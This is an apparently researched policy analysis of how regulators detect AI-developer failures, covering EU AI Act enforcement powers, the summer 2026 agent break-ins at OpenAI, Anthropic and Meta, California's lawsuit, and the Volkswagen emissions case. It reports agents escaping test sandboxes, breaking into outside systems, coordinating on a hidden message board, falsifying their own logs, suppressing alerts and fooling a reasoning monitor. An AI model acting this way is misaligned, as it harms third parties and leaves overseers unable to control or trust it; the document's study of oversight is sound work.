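Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request the documents that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they write. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a provider ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and can fine the provider if it ignores that one too.

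*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. They can ask for access through an API, the interface that lets other programs use a model, or by other means, including the source code. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. To check whether a provider complies, it must also have found the documents insufficient. That finding isn't required when the office is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, a group of 60 independent experts.

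The third power, in *Article 93*, lets the Commission request measures, up to restricting a model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it. The Commission can request measures to comply with the duties that all GPAI providers have, but that provision oddly omits the safety duties of Article 55. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has already raised "serious and substantiated concern". Read literally, the article would require the AI Office to evaluate a model before asking the company to improve its security, even if the company's documents already showed that its security was poor and even though testing a model reveals little about who can copy its weights. The company could avoid this step by offering to fix the problem, and the Commission could then make the offer legally binding.

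The Commission can also fine the company without requesting any measures. Article 101 allows fines if the company intentionally or negligently breaks the safety rules, ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a requested measure. The maximum fine for any of these is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

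The official text of the Act, in the version of 27 July 2026, sets no lower cap on fines for GPAI providers that refuse information or access. *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, by the law firm Freshfields, also gives only the higher figures. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for such refusals. These figures probably come from a different article of the Act, on misleading answers to national authorities.

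The hypothetical company with a turnover of $20 billion would risk a fine of up to $600 million for breaking the safety rules. If the maximum fine for refusing to answer the Commission were 1% of turnover, or $200 million, the company would save money by refusing whenever it expected an honest answer to lead to a larger fine. Under the actual text, the maximum is the same for refusing to answer as for breaking the safety rules. However, fines must be proportionate, so the Commission might have trouble defending the maximum for an unanswered letter.

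Because the cap is based on the previous year's turnover, it is a smaller share of current turnover for a fast-growing company. If a company's turnover rose from $5 billion to $50 billion in a year, a fine in the second year could not exceed $150 million, or 0.3% of that year's turnover.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

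### The year of dialogue and the wait for Mythos

Before these powers took effect, the AI Office relied on technical compliance dialogues, which the Commission calls "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office planned to intensify them after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it.

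There is a good case for this informal approach. The rules are new, and a company may fall short because it does not know what the AI Office considers adequate. Engineers can settle such questions in a meeting, but if the office sends a formal request, lawyers will draft each answer with a possible fine in mind. A small office can also talk to more companies than it can investigate. The FDA's letters about missing trial results suggest that measures much milder than fines can work, although those letters mentioned penalties the agency already had the power to seek.

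The Commission's attempt to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is strong at cyberattacks, is less encouraging. The EU sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026, Stan reports. Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that granting such access would become mandatory in August.

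Anthropic could legally make the EU wait because the AI Office could not yet compel access. It may have had good reasons to limit who could use a model with dangerous abilities. But the delay shows that dialogue is a weak tool when a company would rather not share something. Access to a dangerous model is most useful to a regulator before other companies have built similar ones, so a delay of several months can remove much of its value.

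A company may also be unable to give access even if it wants to. According to China Daily (2026), Anthropic suspended two of its most powerful models in the same month, after an order from the US Department of Commerce on national security grounds. The suspension affected users in Europe. If a future order also covered foreign governments, a company might have to choose between breaking American law and refusing a request under Article 92.

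### Which companies received which questions

The formal requests that the AI Office sent to more than 30 companies in August 2026, which press reports often mention, were mostly about copyright. Two days later, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the AI Office had sent a separate set of safety questions only to some developers of the "most advanced" models. This fits Mätzler's account, in which providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

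Virkkunen said the AI Office had not sent safety questions to every provider because it had already had a very close dialogue with some of them. A company that cooperates informally may therefore avoid a formal request, which gives companies a useful incentive to cooperate. But the public then cannot tell whether a company that received no request has satisfied the AI Office or is still talking to it.

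The safety questions covered three subjects:

- **Security.** The AI Office asked how companies protect their models and the buildings and machines that house them, so that neither people nor an AI system could steal a model. Virkkunen later added that it had asked whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.
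- **Outside evaluators.** The office wanted to know how much access companies give to external testers, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring.** It asked how companies watch what people do with a model after its release.

All three concern conduct that the public cannot see, but some answers are easier to check than others. If a company exaggerates how much access it gives outside testers, the testers know and the AI Office can ask them, but no comparable outsider knows how well a company guards its model weights.

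Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies in October as recipients of requests. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. According to Constantin, who cites the broadcaster Euronews, the office judged those documents insufficient before it sent formal requests. The Commission had previously described this approach of using compulsion where dialogue fell short.

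The Commission sent both companies more questions in November. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. On 9 October, the scientific panel had held a special meeting on that subject and on loss of control.

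It is somewhat worrying that the Commission still had to ask for the number of incidents in November, because companies have a duty to report serious ones without being asked. The Commission might only have been checking reports it already had, or its question might have covered incidents too minor to report. But it might also not have trusted the reports to be complete.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation, requested measure or fine under the safety rules so far.

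### Do the rules cover a model that is still in testing?

The break-ins that led to these questions happened while the companies were testing their models, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to that stage. The argument that it does not rests on the Act's definition of a GPAI model, which leaves out models still in research or development. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that a second article excludes the same activities from the scope of the whole Act. If an unreleased model is not a GPAI model, its developer has no Article 55 duties for it, whatever the model does during a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the two cases as the first test of this boundary.

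However, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. Those words would have little purpose if a provider could ignore everything that happened before release. The duty to notify the Commission during development also shows that the Act applies before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

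These arguments can be partly reconciled by reading the Act as giving a company no duties for a model it never sells, but requiring it to account for the whole history of a model it does sell. On this reading, a company whose model escaped during testing could not release it in Europe without having assessed and reduced the risk of another escape. But the company would not have broken the rules when the model escaped, and might never have to answer for a model it kept for its own use.

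Whether the exclusion applies depends on which model was involved in each incident, because it covers only research done before a model reaches the market. It would not apply if a company was testing a model already on the European market. If the company was testing a modified version of such a model, whether the modification had created a new model would be open to legal dispute.

Internal use raises a similar problem. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission explained that a model also counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. But the Act defines putting a system into service by reference to use in the EU, and the largest American companies do much of their research in the United States, so the Act may not cover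 a model they use there as a private research assistant.

The dispute gives companies some control over which models the rules cover, because they decide when to release a model. A company worried about its duties could keep a powerful model in "testing" for longer while its staff used it every day. If the European courts adopt the narrow reading, SB 53, which covers models still in training, would cover more of what companies do before release than the EU's rules would.

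Despite the uncertainty, the AI Office can currently request any information it needs to judge whether the advanced models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell in Europe comply with the rules. That plausibly includes how each company contains its models during testing. A fine for the break-ins themselves would be much easier to challenge than a request for information.

### Who checks the answers?

When a regulator requests information from a company, the reply is still the company's own account. In a November open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others urged EU leaders to build up the capacity to verify what providers declare, such as the computing power they use and the results of their safety tests. They argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

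The AI Office could check some of these claims better than others. If a company reports that its model fails at a type of cyberattack, independent experts can repeat the test through an API. They would need the company's records to confirm how much computing power went into training. They would need even more to establish whether the company ran a test before release or only afterwards, or whether its staff followed the security rules day to day. Singh and colleagues regarded these properties as unenforceable from black-box access.

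McNeil reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment to the Act gave the Commission power to inspect AI systems that a company builds on its own model. A chatbot made by the model's developer would be one example. These inspections would concern the rules for systems rather than the duties in Article 55, so it is uncertain how much they could contribute to a case about a model.

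A formal question from the AI Office makes lying riskier, even without an inspection. Before the question, a company with poor security could hide the problem by staying silent. Now it has to put a false statement in writing to mislead the Office, and the engineers and lawyers who prepare the answer may recognize that it is false. In the detection formula, this increases the number of people who know they are looking at a violation, and any of them could show the written answer to the authorities.

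Checking answers also takes staff. In June, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. At the end of July, the Commission announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies. Some of them may belong to the 36-person enforcement unit that Stan described. According to Christoph, a report by Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising GPAI models by 2030.

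The safety unit therefore has about a quarter of the recommended staff, or half if all 38 are additional and work on GPAI models. The present gap is less alarming than it looks, because the recommendation is for 2030 and Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement. The AI Office also has far fewer companies to watch than the FDA, which oversees thousands of overdue trials. A team of 40 could get to know the dozen or so leading developers quite well.

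But the work requires rare skills. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had recruited several strong researchers but lacked a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. The office has since appointed an adviser. The July amendment also made it responsible for supervising many AI systems as well as models, so the same staff will have to divide their time between the two.

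### How long enforcement takes

The EU already supervises large technology companies through documents and risk assessments under its Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest online platforms since August 2023. Like the AI Act, the DSA puts the Commission directly in charge of the most important companies. This avoids the uneven enforcement across 27 countries seen under the EU's data protection law. The DSA's maximum fine is 6% of turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for developers of advanced models.

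Within months of the DSA taking effect, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph argues that the early cases still mattered because platforms that might have treated the law as a formality changed their approach when they saw the Commission asking detailed questions. This is plausible and resembles what managers told Thornton and colleagues about hearing of penalties elsewhere, but Christoph does not measure what the platforms did.

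If the Commission opens its investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have done so four or five months after its powers began, about as fast as it moved against X. AI companies had a full year to prepare before those powers began, while the DSA team had a larger staff and years of experience from competition cases. On this evidence, the AI Office has not been especially slow to start.

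Cases can take years to finish. The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, in December 2025, about two years after opening the case. An AI company could release several generations of models in that time, so a decision might concern a model that nobody uses any more. The fine could still deter the company and its competitors from similar conduct, but it would do little for people exposed to the original risk. They would depend on the Commission's power to restrict a model or on a binding promise from the company.

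Companies probably cannot avoid fines by waiting. Rijo explains that in October the Commission proposed a five-year time limit for imposing fines in its cases about AI systems. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. The draft does not apply to models, but it shows that the Commission expects AI cases to take a long time.

Christoph recommended that the AI Office ask all signatories early on to show how they were keeping their commitments, which would have revealed gaps before companies got used to them. Instead, the office combined continuing dialogue with safety questions for a selected group. This saves staff time but makes the office more dependent on the companies it trusts. A company could be open in meetings and still leave out a fact that would have prompted a formal request.

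### Pressure from Washington

Most of the companies with the strictest duties are American, and enforcing the rules against them could lead the US government to retaliate. Stan reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Tariffs would hurt European exporters outside the AI industry, so the Commission may have to weigh the safety benefit of a large fine against their losses. If AI companies expect it to hold back, fines of up to the 3% cap will deter them less.

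The pressure may have eased since then. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported in November that the EU hoped the US midterm elections had weakened Trump, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. The EU wants to use this opening to seek a global agreement on AI. That could also make European leaders more cautious, if they want American cooperation more than they want to impose a fine.

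The Commission has kept questioning OpenAI and Anthropic despite the tariff threat, and it fined Google even though earlier fines had annoyed Trump. There is no public evidence that trade policy has changed a decision under the AI Act. But if the Commission had decided not to open a case for that reason, the public would probably not know.

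## How the AI agent break-ins of summer 2026 came to light

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An agent is an AI system that works through a task with little human direction. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins by their own models. The EU's AI Office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about these incidents, but as far as the public record shows, no regulator discovered any of them.

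### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the attack. The dates come from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both of which OpenAI published on 26 August.

In late May, an internal team noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. The team also saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, although each was supposed to work alone.

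On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and found a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Its agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

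OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though colleagues had twice come across such messages. In the formula for detection, each person who knows about a violation adds to the chance of exposure. Several people at OpenAI knew something, but apparently they never combined what they knew. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

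### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, evidently unaware that its own agents were the attackers, asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents attacking its own research systems. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

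The two sides in California's later lawsuit describe this discovery differently. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The California Attorney General writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The technical report partly supports both versions. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but for different activity, and establishing the connection required both companies' records.

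OpenAI went public a day after it linked the attack to itself. But Hugging Face already had the server's name and would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. The quick disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if nobody else knew about an incident.

OpenAI says in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face and the maker of the compromised software, but it does not mention notifying California or any other authority. Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, so OpenAI may have filed one without the public knowing. It may also have had no duty to report a break-in that injured nobody. The public therefore cannot tell whether California's reporting rule worked in the best-known AI incident since the rule took effect.

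### What METR was allowed to investigate

OpenAI invited METR to examine the incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. They analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and roughly 700 had joined the attack.

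METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the work. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning in late May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident were also out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of the terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes.

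METR could therefore give an independent account of what the agents did, but not of what OpenAI's staff knew or why they let the evaluation continue on 27 June. A regulator deciding whether a company had followed its own safety rules would mostly need information about what staff knew and why they acted as they did.

METR also disclosed that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it worried its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It says this worry affected some drafting and editing decisions, but that it stands by its conclusions. In OpenAI's favour, the company twice invited the investigators back, the second time to give them more complete data after they had pointed out gaps.

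The investigation also showed that logs can be unreliable. In about 7% of the records METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the cases METR saw were small, but an inspector who relied on such logs would have to check that they were genuine.

### Anthropic searches its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to search its past hacking evaluations for similar cases. It found suspicious records and stopped all hacking evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three break-ins among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organizations on 27 July and disclosed the break-ins publicly on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

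Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environment, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real organization's data. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before it published, and neither had noticed the break-in.

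The three incidents involved six runs in total, or about one in 23,500. Somebody who read the records of 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. An occasional spot check by the company or an inspector would almost certainly have missed them all.

In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its full AI-assisted search had missed. These records revealed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other break-ins of similar severity. METR had not yet examined the newly found records, so preparing for an outside review was enough to expose the January case.

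Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models' behaviour, because the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed, and that their reasoning had been biased towards carrying on. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a less flattering account, but the revision is a reason not to treat a company's first report as final.

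The table compares how long the two companies took to identify the break-ins.

| Break-in | When it began | When the developer identified it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | 24 July | 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | 7 months |

OpenAI had the shortest delay, but it also had a victim that noticed and went public. Without one, Anthropic took months.

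Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than OpenAI's was. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

### Meta and the shared testing firm

Meta's case became public about a week after Anthropic's. Meta said one of its models had exploited a weakness in another organization's service after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular said this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had already disclosed, and that the model had not escaped from a secure environment.

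It is unclear whether Meta came forward voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reported that the news site The Information was first to publish the story, on 6 August, citing unnamed sources, and that Meta then confirmed it. In a letter to Meta, the U.S. Senate (2026) dated the company's disclosure to 5 August and questioned whether Meta could detect such behaviour as it happened.

Anthropic and Meta both used Irregular, so Anthropic's discovery gave the firm and its other clients reason to check their tests. This may be how Meta's case came to light, though neither company has confirmed it in these accounts. A testing firm with several clients can spot a problem that each client would otherwise have to find alone, but it can also repeat the same mistake for all of them.

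### California investigates and sues

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September. He sued the company on 16 November and announced the lawsuit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He also alleges that it misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight during testing, then failing to follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims.

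The claims about misleading statements and broken policies resemble violations of SB 53, but the complaint's introduction does not mention that law. Bonta instead cites the unfair competition law, which lets him challenge unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices without showing that the risk was catastrophic as SB 53 defines it. Because the unfair competition law covers unlawful practices, the state could in principle also use a breach of SB 53 to support its case. Bonta's public nuisance claim concerns harm to rights that a whole community shares, and would let a court order OpenAI to remove the danger.

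The penalties depend heavily on how a court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). At that rate, one defendant would need 400 violations to owe $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for a single violation. If a court counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a violation, 200,000 customers would bring the total for the two defendants to $1 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could matter more than the penalties.

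OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He also said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, with detailed technical and independent reports, and had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office.

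Bonta disputes that OpenAI has been transparent. He says the company admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. By his figures, OpenAI's public statements covered at most about a third of the incidents. This does not by itself prove a violation, because no law requires a company to publish every incident, and many of the undisclosed ones may have been minor.

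Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the same accusation. OpenAI could have lawful reasons to withhold some material, such as legal privilege or the security of other organizations. Even so, the state obtained a number that the public did not have, which is some evidence that official demands can reveal internal failures even when a company resists. But California made its demands only after a public attack gave it a reason to investigate.

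Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups filed their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of further incidents, including unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The groups claim that the companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds and then thousands of such events. If that is even roughly right, the companies described only a small fraction of the incidents in detail.

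### Which ways of finding out worked?

Hugging Face noticed a large attack and had the skill to investigate it, but the organizations that Anthropic's models entered noticed nothing. Victims therefore seem to reliably report break-ins only when the damage is obvious or their own security is good. They can also report only what happens to them, so when a company's agents attack its own systems, as OpenAI's did in July, there is no outside victim to report it.

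Companies found the smaller cases only after they decided to search their own logs. OpenAI's announcement seems to have prompted Anthropic to search. Anthropic had kept the records of its April incident for about three months without discovering the incident.

Outside investigators mostly explained incidents that others had already found. As an exception, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case from its own tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. According to The Decoder, METR has called on companies to log misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the worst cases. Such reviews would help most with incidents that nobody has yet recognized as serious.

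No employee is publicly known to have exposed any of these break-ins, although The Information's sources on Meta could have been insiders. Employees exposed 17% of the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, but there are far too few AI incidents to compare the rates. Staff who see an agent misbehave also have less reason to call a journalist than staff who see managers falsify accounts, because they may see the misbehavior as a technical fault that colleagues are already fixing.

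### What protects an employee who speaks up

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or from using contracts to stop them from reporting it. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and normally share the reports with directors and senior officers every quarter. If that channel works, a warning like the one in late May could reach people beyond the team that first saw it.

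SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to see something alarming may not qualify, and an employee of an outside testing firm such as Irregular does not. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a breach of the law, but it may not protect those who report dangerous conduct that is legal. SB 53 does not list journalists among the people an employee may safely report to.

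Employees also have to judge whether SB 53 would protect them for reporting what they have seen. It does so if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. In late May, the OpenAI team had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet. At that point, it would have been hard to argue that this could lead to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

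The AI Office's whistleblower tool lets people with a professional connection to a provider send information securely and anonymously, and the office can reply without learning who they are. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. But it works through the national laws of EU countries, which an engineer in San Francisco would find hard to use against an American employer. For most staff at the leading laboratories, the tool's main protection is probably anonymity, which is weak if only a few people knew the information.

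Neither SB 53 nor the EU's tool offers a financial reward, although Dyck and colleagues' findings suggest that rewards encourage reporting more than legal protections do. AI safety staff may care less about money than accountants do, but they may give up valuable company shares if they lose their jobs.

### A company cannot report what it does not know

In February, Anthropic could not have reported its January break-in because it did not know about it. Penalties for hiding an incident have no effect on a company that does not know one occurred. SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical incident starts when the developer discovers it, so a company that never searches its records may never have to report one.

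Such a rule can even give a company a reason not to look for break-ins. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its records contain an undiscovered break-in. A thorough search would cost $2 million, and disclosing a break-in would cost another $20 million in fines and lost business, so the expected cost of searching is $12 million. If the company doesn't search and an outsider exposes a break-in, the company loses $100 million. Searching is cheaper only if outsiders would expose an existing break-in more than 24% of the time. A larger fine for concealing known incidents would not change that 24% threshold.

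A regulator could encourage companies to search for incidents by treating those that report their own more leniently. If that halved the cost of disclosure to $10 million, the company would search whenever the chance of outside exposure was above 14%. A law could instead punish companies for failing to monitor their agents. If exposure cost an unprepared company $200 million, searching would be worthwhile whenever the chance of exposure was above 12%. Searching may also help the company prevent the next break-in, a benefit these calculations leave out.

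OpenAI's announcement probably made other companies think outsiders were more likely to discover their incidents, since journalists and governments were now looking for similar ones. The timing of Anthropic's search fits this. But Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that the victims had apparently not noticed, and later a fourth, so it may have acted more out of concern for safety or for its reputation for candour than out of fear of exposure.

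Even a company that wants to detect misbehaviour by its own agents may struggle to do so. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Boone's account of Bonta's lawsuit. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reviews models' reasoning after the fact and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Its other new monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

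In California's lawsuit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI both hid what it knew and "ignored or missed" warning signs. If he wins on the second point, companies will have a strong reason to monitor their agents. But he also uses OpenAI's own count of more than 80 incidents against it, evidence he would not have had if the company had never counted. Unless courts and regulators treat a failure to look for incidents at least as severely as a long list of them, some companies may conclude that keeping poor records is safer.

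## Volkswagen's emissions software

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests, even though a deliberate violation that lasts for years seems too risky for a company with a well-known brand and about 600,000 employees. The company pleaded guilty in 2017. The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which includes an account of events that Volkswagen accepted as true, puts the number of cars sold in the United States at about 585,000. Press reports cited in a staff memo for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on “Volkswagen’s Emissions Cheating Allegations”* (2015) suggested that about 11 million cars worldwide could be affected.

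### A test that every carmaker knew in advance

A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the United States without a certificate from the EPA. The carmaker has to apply for each model year, submit the results of emissions tests, and describe every feature that changes how the emissions controls work. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues separate certificates for that state. The EPA runs some tests itself but relies heavily on the manufacturers' results.

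In the standard emissions test, a driver runs the car in place on a set of rollers, called a dynamometer, following a fixed pattern of speeds that the government publishes. The fixed pattern makes results comparable and treats all manufacturers alike, but it also lets them program their cars to recognize the test. US law therefore bans "defeat devices", which weaken the emissions controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage.

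Volkswagen's software checked whether the car was following the published driving pattern for the emissions test. If it was, the car kept its emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, within the legal limit. On the road, the car switched to another mode and sometimes emitted 35 times the limit. In 2013 a manager approved an addition that also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which drivers don't turn during a test on a dynamometer.

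Regulators would not have caught Volkswagen by running the standard test more often or spending more on it. The EPA's vehicle emissions office had 340 staff and a budget of about $100 million a year, and its director, Christopher Grundler, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that he would not "blame our budget" for missing the cheating.

### Three diesels on the road

The people who exposed Volkswagen found the fraud by accident. European researchers had found that diesel cars emitted on average four to seven times the EU's NOx limits on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, wanted to use diesels sold under stricter American rules to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. The ICCT gave West Virginia University about $69,000 for the project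 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three vehicles fitted with portable measuring equipment and driven through Californian cities, along highways and up mountains. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) also ran the standard test on two of them in its laboratory. The report does not name the models, but the House committee's memo identifies two of the three as a Volkswagen Jetta and a Passat.

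| Vehicle | NOx on the road | NOx in the standard test |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Less than half the limit |
| Third diesel | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit in hills | Not tested |

The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. The laboratory test includes a cold start, which usually raises NOx emissions, whereas the road drives began with a warm engine. That difference should have lowered the road figures. The researchers had also checked all three vehicles for faults and found none.

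The third vehicle showed that a diesel could meet the American limit on most kinds of road, although it used much more fuel than the other two. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three vehicles.

### Fifteen months of false explanations

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. The next month, a task force briefed a manager on what discovery could cost the company, including the fines per car. Managers then decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. Grundler said that Volkswagen told CARB "multiple different stories", each of them plausible.

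Volkswagen's explanations were plausible because a diesel's emissions vary with speed, temperature and terrain. Even the Passat had met the limit while cruising on flat roads during parts of a long drive between California and Washington State. The road measurements proved that the cars polluted too much but could not show the cause.

In December 2014 Volkswagen began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars, which it said would fix the problem. Around that time, it also installed a software update that it presented as an improvement but that made the cars better at recognizing emissions tests.

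CARB let the recall go ahead but tested the repaired cars itself, in the laboratory and on the road, and found little improvement. CARB and the EPA then refused to certify the 2016 models for sale until Volkswagen explained the emissions. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee ignored a script that managers had approved and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the regulators announced the violation on 18 September.

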